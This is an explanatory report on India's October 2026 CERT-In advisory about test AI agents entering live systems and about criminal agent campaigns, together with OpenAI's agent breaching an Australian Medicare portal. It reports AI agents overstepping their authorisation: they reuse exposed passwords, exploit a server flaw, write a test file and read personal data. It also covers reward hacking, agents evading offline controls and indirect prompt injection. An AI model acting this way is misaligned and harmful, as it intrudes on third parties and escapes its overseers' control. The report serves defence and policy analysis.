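# India's October 2026 report of AI agents entering live systems, and the other countries with similar reports

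## AI agents, tests on the open internet and what "rogue" means

An AI agent is an AI system that plans work, runs commands, uses tools and acts on the internet with little or no human direction. In 2026, AI companies and governments reported that agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems while developers were training or testing the agents. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), which handles cyber incidents for the country, published India's report on 15 October 2026 as one of its public warnings, called *Advisories*. Journalists called the agents "rogue", a word they also use for quite different things.

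### How an agent works

The core of an agent is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding a second program, the harness, which looks for commands in the model's output, carries them out and returns the results to the model as new text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, divides this cycle into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal or uses up its budget.

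*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small agent that uses the web to answer questions. The model receives a question and a description of two tools, one that runs Google searches and one that reads web pages. On each turn, it writes out some reasoning about what to do next, then either a tool call or a final answer. If it writes a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the text so far, all of which the model receives on its next turn. The run ends when the model gives an answer or reaches ten turns, and nobody approves the individual turns.

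That agent can do little harm, because it can only search and read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "action space" for the tools and permissions an agent has and the systems it can communicate with. Many agents have a much larger action space than this one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already on the market, covers only systems that can make consequential decisions without continuous user input and can pursue a broad objective such as "make money" by breaking it into smaller goals. In practice, its criteria require write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools. An agent with a command line and a network connection can do most of what a person at the same keyboard could, including entering a password.

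### Why developers test agents on the real internet

An agent is under test when its developer or an evaluator runs it for training, research or evaluation rather than for a customer. In training, the developer gives the model many tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An evaluation uses similar tasks only to measure what the model can do. Both kinds of run can lead to unauthorised access. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation".

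Developers do much of this work in sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute the model's actions and restrict what code it can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. OpenAI wrote that it disables internet access "for some tasks", so a sandbox may be online during others.

Many agents are meant to work on the web, which is an obvious reason to leave the internet connection on. *DeepResearcher* (2025) argues for training them there because a fixed collection of documents limits what an agent can search for, and an agent that has practised only on such a collection may cope badly with the variety and unpredictability of the open web. Wan and colleagues gave 1,176 questions to agents built on models of the same size. Three agents trained on a static or simulated web answered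 19%, 41% and 51% correctly, while those trained on the live web answered between 57% and 71% correctly. The comparison is loose because the agents also differed in their training questions, learning methods and training length.

Live web access during training looks useful for search agents but not indispensable. *SearchGym* (2026) describes agents that trained entirely in an offline simulation and then carried their skills over to the real web. They did 10.4% better, in relative terms, than an agent trained on static copies of Wikipedia. Someone still has to run an agent on the real web to find out whether skills from a simulation carry over.

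OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do and what safeguards they would need on release. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because a model that refuses every hacking task scores low whatever its ability. But it means that a model may be running with its weakest safeguards while it is still inside the company, before anyone outside has heard of it.

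### How a run strays: an invented example

Suppose a developer is training a research agent and asks it to use public sources to report what each of five town councils spent on road repairs last year. The agent has a web browser, a command line and an open internet connection.

1. The agent plans to take the councils one at a time. It searches for their accounts and copies the figures for four of them.
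2. The fifth council's spending page returns an error: access denied.
3. The agent looks for the same figure in newspaper reports and old copies of the page, and finds nothing.
4. It searches for the name of the council's finance system. One result is a public code repository, a site where programmers share their work. A contractor has left a settings file there with the system's address, a user name and a password.
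5. The agent runs a command that logs in to the finance system with that password.
6. The system returns the spending table, along with suppliers' bank details. The agent puts the road-repair figure in its answer, and the grading program marks the answer correct.

The agent exceeds its authorisation at step 5. Before that, it has only opened pages that anyone may open, including the settings file. The password in that file is an exposed credential, meaning a password, key or connection setting left where outsiders can find it. The finance system is a live system, meaning that an organisation really uses it, rather than a simulated target built for a test.

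An agent exceeds its task authorisation when it does something that neither the assigned task nor the owner of the affected system permitted. At step 5, the agent had neither permission. The task called for public sources, and the council never agreed to let outsiders use the contractor's account. Leaving the password exposed was careless, but it wasn't consent. If the council had published a guest password on its website, the login would be unobjectionable. If the developer had told the agent to use any password it found, the agent would be within its task, and the developer would be the intruder.

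The agent logs in without being told to, and quite possibly nobody notices. In the council's records, the visit looks like the contractor signing in. The developer sees a correct answer and has to review the record of the run to learn how the agent got it.

Most people would have been happy for the agent to stop at step 3 and report four of the five figures, but training can push an agent to keep going. In Wan and colleagues' set-up, every turn except the last gets a reward of zero, and the last reward depends on the quality of the answer, regardless of how the agent got it. This hardly matters for an agent that can only search and read. But under the same scoring rule, an agent with a command line gets as much reward for a figure from behind a login as for one from a published report.

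Researchers call the general problem reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a task by completing it in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's account includes an old example of a program playing a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. In a recent example from the same account, an agent tasked with recreating a software package exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward.

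Persistence makes this worse, because an agent that stops after three failed searches never reaches the settings file in step 4. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on evaluation tasks, even ones that appeared impossible, and that some turned to riskier methods as they put more effort into reasoning.

A developer can lose track of an agent by allowing it too much, as in the invented case, where the developer had switched the internet on. This can also happen when a developer trusts controls that fail. In the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI's agents got around the controls that were supposed to keep them offline.

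### Three things the press calls "rogue AI"

The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) used "rogue" for agents under test, like the one in the example. CERT-In said more drily that the agents "exceeded their assigned task authorization". A person had given them a legitimate goal, and they pursued it by means that nobody had approved.

Criminals also use agents as tools. In these cases a person chooses the victim and the purpose, and the agent does as it is told. If a thief tells an agent to steal the bank details from the council's finance system, the agent may use the same password, but it has not strayed from its instructions. These cases are easily confused with those of agents that stray, because CERT-In covered both in a single advisory and described both as incidents in which the attacker was an AI agent. Hindustan Times' *The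 two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) separated them: some agents had strayed out of companies' safety tests, and criminals had run the others.

An agent can also go wrong because hostile text misleads it. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Suppose one of the five councils' web pages contained a line, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system that read it to send its saved passwords to a certain address. An agent that obeyed would be acting for whoever planted the line. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Vatsa, 2026) uses the word "rogue" in discussing this attack, agents that escaped from a sandbox, and attackers who manipulate a company's own authorised agents. Vatsa is an adviser at the Data Security Council of India, an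 industry body.

This report covers only agents that exceed their task. The distinction matters a great deal for deciding who should answer for an intrusion, though it may seem less important to the organisation whose system was entered, since changing the exposed password would have stopped the thief as well as the test agent. A criminal's use of an agent is a case for the police. When hostile text misleads an agent, attention turns to whoever planted the text and to the organisation that gave the agent its permissions. When an agent under test exceeds its task, the developer chose the task, tools, scoring and barriers, and only the developer could have changed them. The categories overlap somewhat. In the Hugging Face breach, some agents took up goals from messages that other agents had left for them.

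"Rogue" also suggests that an agent has a will of its own, but calling an agent rogue does not show that it has one. In July 2026, an expert quoted on Scimex, an Australian science-news site, set aside the "rogue AI" headline and described a sequence of steps in which the agent found a vulnerability, adapted, obtained credentials and moved through several systems, all while pursuing its assigned goal. Vatsa writes with alarm in his column but concludes that the lesson is that "capability can outrun control", not that AI is becoming evil.

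Still, "accident" would be too mild a word. The agent that copied the software package first wrote in its reasoning, "but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." Such text may or may not be good evidence of a model's intent, but it shows that the question of permission came up and was dismissed before the agent acted.

### What a national cyber agency does

A computer emergency response team gathers reports of attacks, helps victims contain them and warns others who might be attacked. The first one opened in 1988 at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and many governments now run a national team. India's dates from 2004 and is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. *Section 70B(4) in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, available on the legal database Indian Kanoon, lists the team's duties. They include collecting and analysing information on cyber incidents,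 forecasting incidents, coordinating the response and issuing guidelines and advisories.

CERT-In handled more than 2.94 million incidents in 2025 and issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories, according to the Press Information Bureau's *CERT-In* (2026), a government factsheet. That is about one advisory for every 45,000 incidents, so the agency's decision to devote one to AI agents is somewhat significant.

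CERT-In issues advisories so that organisations and users can protect their data and systems, as Vikaspedia's *CERT-In issues directions relating to information security practices* explains. A company that may have left a password in public code needs to know that intruders are using such passwords and how to fix the problem, but not which other company was affected or whose agent was responsible. An advisory therefore gives a warning and instructions, not a full account of an incident or a finding of fault. In its advisory of 15 October, CERT-In named no AI company, model or victim.

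## India: CERT-In's advisory of 15 October 2026

CERT-In rated the advisory, *AI Agents as Attack Vectors* (CIAD-2026-0049), Critical in severity. It covers two sets of incidents. In one, agents that AI companies were testing went beyond their tasks and read the records of Indian organisations. In the other, criminals used freely available agent software to attack Indian organisations for money. The Straits Times described the advisory as India's first official account of models under test breaking into live systems, but CERT-In had been warning about AI and hacking since at least April.

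### CERT-In's earlier warnings in 2026

On 26 April, CERT-In issued the advisory *Defending against frontier AI-driven cyber risks* (CIAD-2026-0020). It warned that the most advanced models could find software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help (Zee Business, *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*, 2026). Its other concerns included automated phishing (Kumar, *India Raises the Alarm*, 2026). CERT-In considered small firms particularly vulnerable because they have limited resources for security (Lokmat Times, *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid ‘Mythos’ concerns*).

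CERT-In's April advisory was a forecast of AI-driven cyber threats. The OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, notes that CERT-In reported no specific incidents.

A month later, on 25 May, CERT-In (2026) published a 38-page blueprint for protecting digital infrastructure from attackers who use AI. Its main argument is that attackers need less and less time to exploit a weakness, so it matters more how long an organisation leaves a weak password or a badly configured system exposed. An organisation that checks its systems only occasionally may therefore find a weakness too late.

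JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the blueprint responds to attackers' growing use of language models and autonomous agents. JSA (2026) also describes a section on the AI systems that organisations adopt, in which CERT-In recommends that they keep an inventory of these systems, log their use and test them for prompt injection. The agents in JSA's account belong either to attackers or to the organisations themselves, so it does not cover an AI company's test agent that enters an organisation's systems without permission.

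*CERT-In AI War Room* (राज, 2026) reported in Hindi in July that the agency had opened a special unit to look for weaknesses in advanced foreign models and strengthen India's defences.

The last warning before the advisory, on 9 October, concerned payments (CIAD-2026-0046). The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) describes attacks on digital lenders, payment providers, wallet operators and similar firms. The attackers stole credentials for the firms' APIs, the interfaces through which one program gives commands to another. They then ordered transfers directly and moved the money into mule accounts, bank accounts that criminals use to pass on stolen funds. They may have used AI tools. CERT-In has not said whether these attacks were connected to the criminal campaign it described six days later.

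### The cases that AI companies disclosed

More than one AI company told CERT-In that its models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations "during research and evaluation activity on the internet". The companies had discovered this in internal reviews. None of the organisations had detected the access.

Hindustan Times called the runs safety tests, but CERT-In's wording is broader. It could cover a test of hacking ability or an agent practising ordinary web research, like the one in the invented example about road repairs. CERT-In wrote that the models exceeded the authorisation of their tasks, but it did not describe the tasks, so outsiders can't judge how far the agents went beyond their limits or how clearly the developers had set them.

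The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had exposed. Some of these were in application configuration, the settings a program reads when it starts, which often include a database's address and password. These settings should stay on the organisation's own computers, but a badly configured web server may send the configuration file to anyone who requests it, and some programmers include the settings in an app that customers download.

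Others were in public code repositories. A repository keeps past versions of a program, so even after a programmer deletes a password from the code, anyone can still find it in an older version.

CERT-In also blamed "permissive cloud service roles". A role is a set of permissions that a company attaches to a user or a program in its rented cloud systems. If the role for anonymous visitors lets them read a customer database, an agent can read it without a password. It is not entirely clear from CERT-In's sentence whether the agents found credentials through such roles or just used the access that the roles gave them. The Hacker News understood it to mean that they used the access.

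CERT-In did not describe the test agents as exploiting any software flaw. The news site TechCrunch contrasted the Indian cases with the breach at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents used software flaws to run code on the company's servers. It wrote that the agents in India "appear to have simply used the access left lying around" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing*, 2026). The word "appear" is warranted because CERT-In did not describe any single case from start to finish.

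Once inside, the agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. CERT-In called this the "recorded activity". The recording was probably in the AI companies' own logs, since the organisations had noticed nothing. That would make the companies the main source for what their agents did. They came forward without being ordered to, which counts in their favour, but they also have an interest in giving a mild account.

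CERT-In also did not say whether the personal data the agents read included that of Indian citizens, as Deshmukh (2026) points out in *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚*, a Japanese translation of an analysis in The Hindu. The records could have concerned customers, employees or people abroad.

### One password, found more than once

CERT-In also reported that, in the disclosed incidents, agents were "re-deriving and re-using the same exposed credential in separate operations". This means that agents worked out the same password or key from exposed material in more than one operation, and used it each time.

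The repeated use of the same credential makes the intrusions harder to dismiss as flukes. Developers often start each agent run with no memory of earlier ones. If they did so here, the agents found the credential independently, and others with similar tasks might well do the same. The credential still worked the second time, so nobody had replaced it after the first operation. The developer's monitoring did not prevent the second operation, whatever it detected after the first.

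CERT-In left out facts that affect how much can be concluded from this. The operations may have been weeks apart, or they may have run at the same time on the same afternoon, leaving the developer and the victim little chance to react. CERT-In also did not say whether all the agents belonged to one company. It would be considerably more worrying if two companies' agents had found the same password.

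It is less surprising that the organisations did not notice the access. As in the road-repair example, a login with a valid password attracts little attention, and an intruder who only reads leaves no missing files or broken services. CERT-In went further, writing that the organisations "could not detect" the access on their own, but it did not explain what they lacked.

If victims don't notice an intrusion, it becomes known only when the developer reviews its old runs, recognises the intrusion and decides to report it. A company that skipped any of these steps would not appear in CERT-In's account. The number of disclosed cases is therefore a minimum estimate of how many intrusions occurred, and a company with many disclosed cases may simply have looked harder than its competitors.

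### The criminal campaign

CERT-In found the other set of incidents through its own threat hunting, searching for signs of intruders without waiting for an alarm or a complaint. It described a campaign against Indian organisations by attackers who wanted money. They used what CERT-In called "AI-native offensive-security frameworks", software packages in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a computer system and exploit them. Security testers use these packages on systems whose owners have hired them, but the packages are public, so criminals can download them too.

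CERT-In reported that people keep misusing and renaming these packages, and that it had seen many copies running on computers in several countries. It took this as a sign that ready-made tools for intrusion by agents are now widely available. The computers' locations are weak evidence of where the attackers are, since criminals commonly rent or hijack machines abroad.

The agents shortened the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours, leaving defenders much less time to detect an attack. For example, a company that reviews suspicious logins every morning has several chances to catch attackers who break in one evening and need three days to find the payment system, but attackers who need only four hours will finish before the next review.

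CERT-In also reported that the attackers ran several agents in parallel for hours to days. This may be consistent with the figure of a few hours, because the longer period could include the search for a way in, or attacks on several victims in turn.

CERT-In did not say how many victims there were or which earlier attacks it meant by "days". Its comparison is therefore rough, but still believable. The Hacker News mentions a separate case from September, reported by Google's threat intelligence group, in which attackers planned, built and ran a campaign with agents that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours.

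Victims that only partly repaired their systems suffered another, larger attack within days. For example, a company might replace the password that the attackers used but overlook a second key in an old version of its code. A human attacker may not bother to search the whole system again, but one with agents can order another full search with little effort.

### Why the two sets of cases should stay apart

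Reports can easily conflate the two because they appear in the same advisory. The New Indian Express's *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) kept them separate, but not every account did.

In every test-agent case, CERT-In learned of the intrusion from the company whose model was responsible. Bot Mutiny, drawing on The Hindu, credited the disclosure of these cases to both the companies' reports and CERT-In's own hunting, which could suggest that the agency had caught some of the agents itself. The difference matters because a government that can find stray agents on its own is in a much stronger position than one that relies on companies to report them.

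Speed is another source of confusion. CERT-In wrote that AI had found and exploited weaknesses "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers" in the incidents it observed. Kanchwala, in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission*, reports this while explaining how the test agents got in. But the only timing CERT-In gave, from days to a few hours, comes from the criminal campaign. The test agents may have been just as fast, but CERT-In published no evidence of it. The repeat attacks on half-repaired systems were also part of the criminal campaign only.

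Merging the cases would also misplace the blame. It would wrongly suggest that the criminals' agents had gone out of control and that the AI companies' agents were stealing data, when CERT-In reported only that they read it.

The remedies also differ. An AI company can stop its test agents by cutting off their network access, and police can pursue a criminal who runs downloaded software on a rented computer, but neither measure works against the other threat. Only repairing the victims' systems protects against both.

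CERT-In applied the Critical rating to the whole advisory, and the criminal campaign alone might have justified it. The rating is therefore weak evidence of how seriously CERT-In takes stray test agents.

### The ordinary weaknesses behind both

The two sets of cases do share a cause. CERT-In described the underlying weaknesses in all the recent incidents with AI agents as "conventional", meaning that security staff have known about them for years. The Hacker News and Deshmukh report the list:

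- Passwords and keys in source code, in the history of public repositories, in configuration files, in apps on customers' devices and on public web pages.
- Old, unused and test APIs that still answer requests from the internet. Staff who have forgotten that an API exists are unlikely to be watching it.
- Keys to payment APIs in plain text, so that anyone who opens the file can use them.
- Roles in cloud services that let ordinary or even anonymous users read and change large amounts of data. CERT-In included "backend-as-a-service" products, which supply an app with a ready-made database and login system.
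- Control panels that anyone on the internet can reach, with weak passwords or without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone).
- Middleware, the software that connects an application to its database and other services, without the latest security updates.

This list covers both the test agents and the criminals, and it does not show which weakness contributed to which incident. The exposed passwords and the cloud roles with broad permissions match what CERT-In wrote about the test agents. The payment keys fit the criminals better and are reminiscent of the 9 October warning, though this similarity doesn't establish that the same people were responsible.

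The most important difference CERT-In describes may be that agents search for these old weaknesses "more exhaustively." A small company that left a password in public code used to be partly protected by its obscurity, because human attackers have limited time and would rather target a bank. An agent can search hundreds of files for one useful line, even at a company no human attacker would have bothered with.

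### What CERT-In asks of organisations

CERT-In asks organisations to treat the May blueprint as a baseline and to take further steps, which The Hacker News sets out. They should first search for exposed credentials in their code and its history, configuration files, their customers' apps, cloud storage and the systems that automatically build and release their software. They should replace every credential they find, delete the old one from the history and then check from outside that the fix worked.

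Replacing an exposed password is essential because deleting it from a repository does not disable copies that someone has already made. The outside check matters because an employee on the company's network may see something different from what a stranger sees.

To prevent new leaks, CERT-In wants organisations to scan each change to their code for passwords before release. It also asks them to keep a full list of their APIs, shut down the ones they no longer use and give each cloud role only the permissions it needs.

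Kanchwala reports that an organisation that confirms unauthorised access should treat its systems as compromised until a forensic examination clears them. This is sensible even for a company that hears from an AI developer that a test agent read a few records, because the agent's access proves that the systems were vulnerable. Others may have got in earlier the same way, and they would have had no reason to tell the company.

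### What CERT-In asks of AI developers

CERT-In also asks developers to change how they run their tests. The most far-reaching request, which Deshmukh reports, is to block outbound network access from research and evaluation environments by default. Developers would then allow only the outside connections that a test requires. If they instead blocked only a list of forbidden addresses, an agent could reach the rest of the internet, including Indian companies that the developers had never heard of and so would not have listed.

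A strict block would have prevented the Indian intrusions if it had held and the victims' systems had not been on the list of permitted addresses. Blocks work well for tests of hacking ability, which can use simulated targets. But they are a poor fit for web-research agents, because nobody can predict which pages the agents will need, and a list long enough to be useful might include the site with the exposed password. Offline simulations like the one in *SearchGym* can replace only part of this web research.

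Kanchwala lists further requests that would help where a block is impractical. Developers should:

- Keep test environments separate from live systems and use fake credentials in tests. An agent that has to practise logging in can then do so without a password to anything real.
- Stop agents from reusing credentials that belong to third parties. In the road-repair example, this would have stopped the agent at the login to the finance system while leaving it free to search the web.
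- Give each run its own short-lived identity, so that investigators can trace an action to a particular run and any access the agent holds soon expires.
- Keep logs that nobody can quietly alter.
- Promptly notify the affected organisations and CERT-In of any unauthorised access.

The request about third-party credentials most directly addresses what happened in India. It is probably also the hardest to carry out, because the developer's software must detect that a piece of text is a password and that the agent has no right to use it. The second check is difficult because a contractor's leaked password can look exactly like a guest password on a public website.

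The logs matter because the victims detected nothing. Without reliable records of its runs, a developer would have had nothing to review or disclose.

### What CERT-In left out

CERT-In named no company, model or victim, and did not identify the sectors in which the affected organisations work. The Hacker News reports that CERT-In also gave no figures for how many companies had reported cases or how many organisations their agents had entered. Kanchwala writes of "several" organisations, but CERT-In used only the plural, which could mean any number above one.

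CERT-In also gave no dates for the agents' intrusions. It wrote that it had received the disclosures "recently", but this refers only to when the companies reported them. If the companies went back through old logs, some of the intrusions may be many months old.

Bot Mutiny notes that CERT-In did not say whether the agents altered any system. CERT-In also did not say whether anyone copied or kept the data. The model can read a record only after the harness has added it to the model's text, so reading a record puts at least a temporary copy on the computers that run the agent. If the developer saves the text of its runs, the personal data may still be in its logs. It would therefore be more useful to know whether the companies have since found and deleted the data.

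CERT-In also did not say whether the affected organisations have been told. An organisation that doesn't know about the intrusion has little reason to change the password, so it may still work for the next agent or criminal. A company can follow the advice and close its gaps, but it can't easily check whether one of these agents has already come through them, because CERT-In published no indicators of compromise (the network addresses and other traces that a company can look for in its own records).

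Some of these omissions are reasonable, because naming a victim whose password still works would point attackers towards it. But that doesn't explain why CERT-In withheld the number of cases or the months they happened, since neither would help an attacker. In its analysis, The Hindu called on the agency to name the companies responsible.

CERT-In has not linked the Indian cases to the Hugging Face breach or to any named company, as Kanchwala notes. OpenAI's agents had already entered Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, but the company's published account of the Australian case discussed only Australian systems. According to Deshmukh, The Hindu analysed the leading AI companies' official statements and found no mention of unauthorised access to Indian systems.

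## Australia: an OpenAI agent in the Medicare statistics portal

The company, the agency and the hour of the Australian intrusion are public, whereas CERT-In withheld the names and dates of the Indian cases. On 18 June 2026, US time, an unreleased OpenAI model that was researching health spending broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It read internal files as well as published figures. OpenAI and the government said they had no evidence that it reached individual medical records.

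OpenAI found the breach in August and told the Australian government in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) described the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

### From a research question to a break-in

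The website is the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, runs it so people can look up figures such as the scheme's spending. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes an anonymous interface from which anyone can download data.

In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the transcript of his announcement, Albanese explained that OpenAI's research team had set an internal model to use the internet to research public spending on medicine. The agent was repeatedly blocked and looked for ways around the blocks. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on government documents, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body.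 It then got into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 am Australian eastern time on 19 June.

The task was about as ordinary as the invented one about road repairs, and the agent strayed at a similar point, after a website had refused it something. Nobody had asked the model to hack anything, but it was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A developer that closely monitored only its hacking tests would have missed a run like this one.

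The agent got in through the public interface, after finding that the server would carry out instructions sent that way. A statistics website should treat a visitor's input as a choice of figures, such as a year or a type of treatment. If the server runs part of that input as a command, a stranger can make it do things its owner never intended. Services Australia's security staff later confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers (specialists who attack a system to find its weak points).

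The Australian case is technically quite different from the Indian cases, which depended on exposed credentials and loose permissions. The agent needed no account or password, so CERT-In's first piece of advice, to search public code for leaked credentials, would not have kept it out. The method is closer to the one used in the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI's agents also made a server run their commands.

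Albanese called the incident a hack. Novaknown objected that this rhetoric went further than the established facts, since the portal exists to give data to anonymous visitors. That objection is fair about how much harm the agent did, but offering data to the public does not give visitors permission to enter other parts of a system. OpenAI itself wrote that its models had accessed the sites in ways "they were not authorised to".

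### What the agent reached

OpenAI gave the fullest list of the agent's actions in a September email to Services Australia, quoted by Information Age. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server, which it then read back.

The test file is the most troubling detail. Researching health spending doesn't require one, but an intruder might create one to find out whether the server accepts changes. Someone who can write files to a server may be able to alter what the website shows or install a program there. OpenAI reported neither. CERT-In's account of the Indian cases mentions only reading, not writing files.

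Whether the agent had written a test file was disputed for a while. Albanese, citing advice from Services Australia, told reporters that the agent had written files to an internal server. On the same day, Novaknown noted that OpenAI's published account mentioned only aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and treated the writing of files as an uncorroborated allegation. OpenAI had told Services Australia about a test file two weeks earlier but left it out of its first public account.

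OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or set up a way to return. Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" and that there was no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, was helping with a forensic investigation.

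The claim about medical records is easy to believe because, according to Albanese, the portal holds non-sensitive statistics. To reach patients' records, the agent would have had to move from the portal into other parts of the network. Smalley and Greig (2026) wrote in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the portal contained "private information". This does not fit Albanese's description unless they meant the internal files.

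### The other government websites

When Albanese made his announcement, investigators were still working out which other government systems the agent had affected. Five days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company had named Services Australia, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two state agencies, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health.

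More than one run was probably involved, because OpenAI wrote of "models" in the plural, and an agent looking for spending on medicine would be unlikely to search a crime statistics bureau.

The incident at the Institute of Health and Welfare is a borderline case. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI did not think it met the company's threshold for disclosure, because what the model did "seemed consistent with public access". Information Age describes a failed attempt to get non-public data. Both accounts can be true, since an agent that tries and fails to get past a barrier obtains only public pages. But they suggest that OpenAI's threshold depends on what an agent obtained rather than what it attempted. A government that wants early warning would also want to hear about failed attempts.

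### Ninety-seven days from breach to announcement

All dates below are in Australian eastern time. Most come from Information Age, which drew on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled in parliament on 23 November. The date the agency first contacted OpenAI comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

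| Event | Date | Days since the previous event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 | 83 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 1 | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw and alerts the Signals Directorate | 15 September | 4 | 88 |
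| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 4 | 92 |
| Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 22 September | 3 | 95 |
| Albanese announces the breach | 24 September | 2 | 97 |

News reports usually say that OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the breach. That figure counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The delay is 83 days if both dates are in the same country's time.

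For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found the breach only because it began reviewing old runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The review unsurprisingly took weeks, since it covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but it is more worrying that nothing alerted the company in June. Without the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI might have found the Australian one much later or never.

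The next 29 days are harder to excuse. The delay may have been slightly longer, because the security team had documented the breach by 12 August and could have known about it earlier. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the Australian agencies a detailed account. But Services Australia could have fixed the flaw knowing only which page was affected and roughly how. While OpenAI investigated, the flaw presumably stayed open to anyone else who found it.

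The Australian government was mostly responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. It spent some of that time checking that the flaw existed and beginning repairs, which an agency should do before a prime minister says anything in public. But Services Australia took 12 days to contact OpenAI, which had offered in its email to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence.

### An email signed "Best"

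OpenAI emailed its notification at 2.42 am on 10 September to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The five-paragraph email described a "security vulnerability". Staff checked the inbox once a day, but they missed the message on the day it arrived and found it the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it.

When a journalist asked Albanese whether he objected to the delay or to the manner of the notification, he said both. He complained that OpenAI had sent the email "to just the public mailbox" of the agency. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. But according to Bot Mutiny, Marles said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

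OpenAI had some reason to choose this address, since security researchers are supposed to report flaws in government websites to inboxes like it. The email was also reasonably specific, naming the affected page and a report file. But such inboxes are meant for outsiders who have noticed a weakness, and OpenAI was reporting that its own model had used one to enter a government server. A reader who saw the words "security vulnerability" could easily have put the message in the queue with other bug reports.

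Services Australia's security staff spent the first working days checking whether the vulnerability was valid, and their chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, heard about the breach only nine days after the email. The tabled messages show that government staff were by then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

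### The government's first measures

Albanese spoke to Altman on the day of the announcement and told him of Australia's "extreme concern". He also set up a task force to carry out a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the task force, working with the cyber security coordinator, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the Office of AI, which coordinates the government's AI policy.

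In the review's PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published the same day, the department described the breach as "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". Misaligned is the AI safety field's word for a system whose behaviour departs from what its developers wanted. The task force was to examine five matters:

- when and how companies should report incidents and flaws involving AI;
- how government agencies share information and pass a problem upwards;
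- what AI companies owe the government during an incident;
- whether existing offences and penalties are enough to deter such incidents;
- how to strengthen the government's own systems.

Albanese also referred the breach to a parliamentary committee on AI and said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the Australian Federal Police. Hacking laws are awkward to apply here because they are generally written for a person who means to get into a system without permission, and the people at OpenAI had asked only for research on spending.

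### OpenAI's apology and new safeguards

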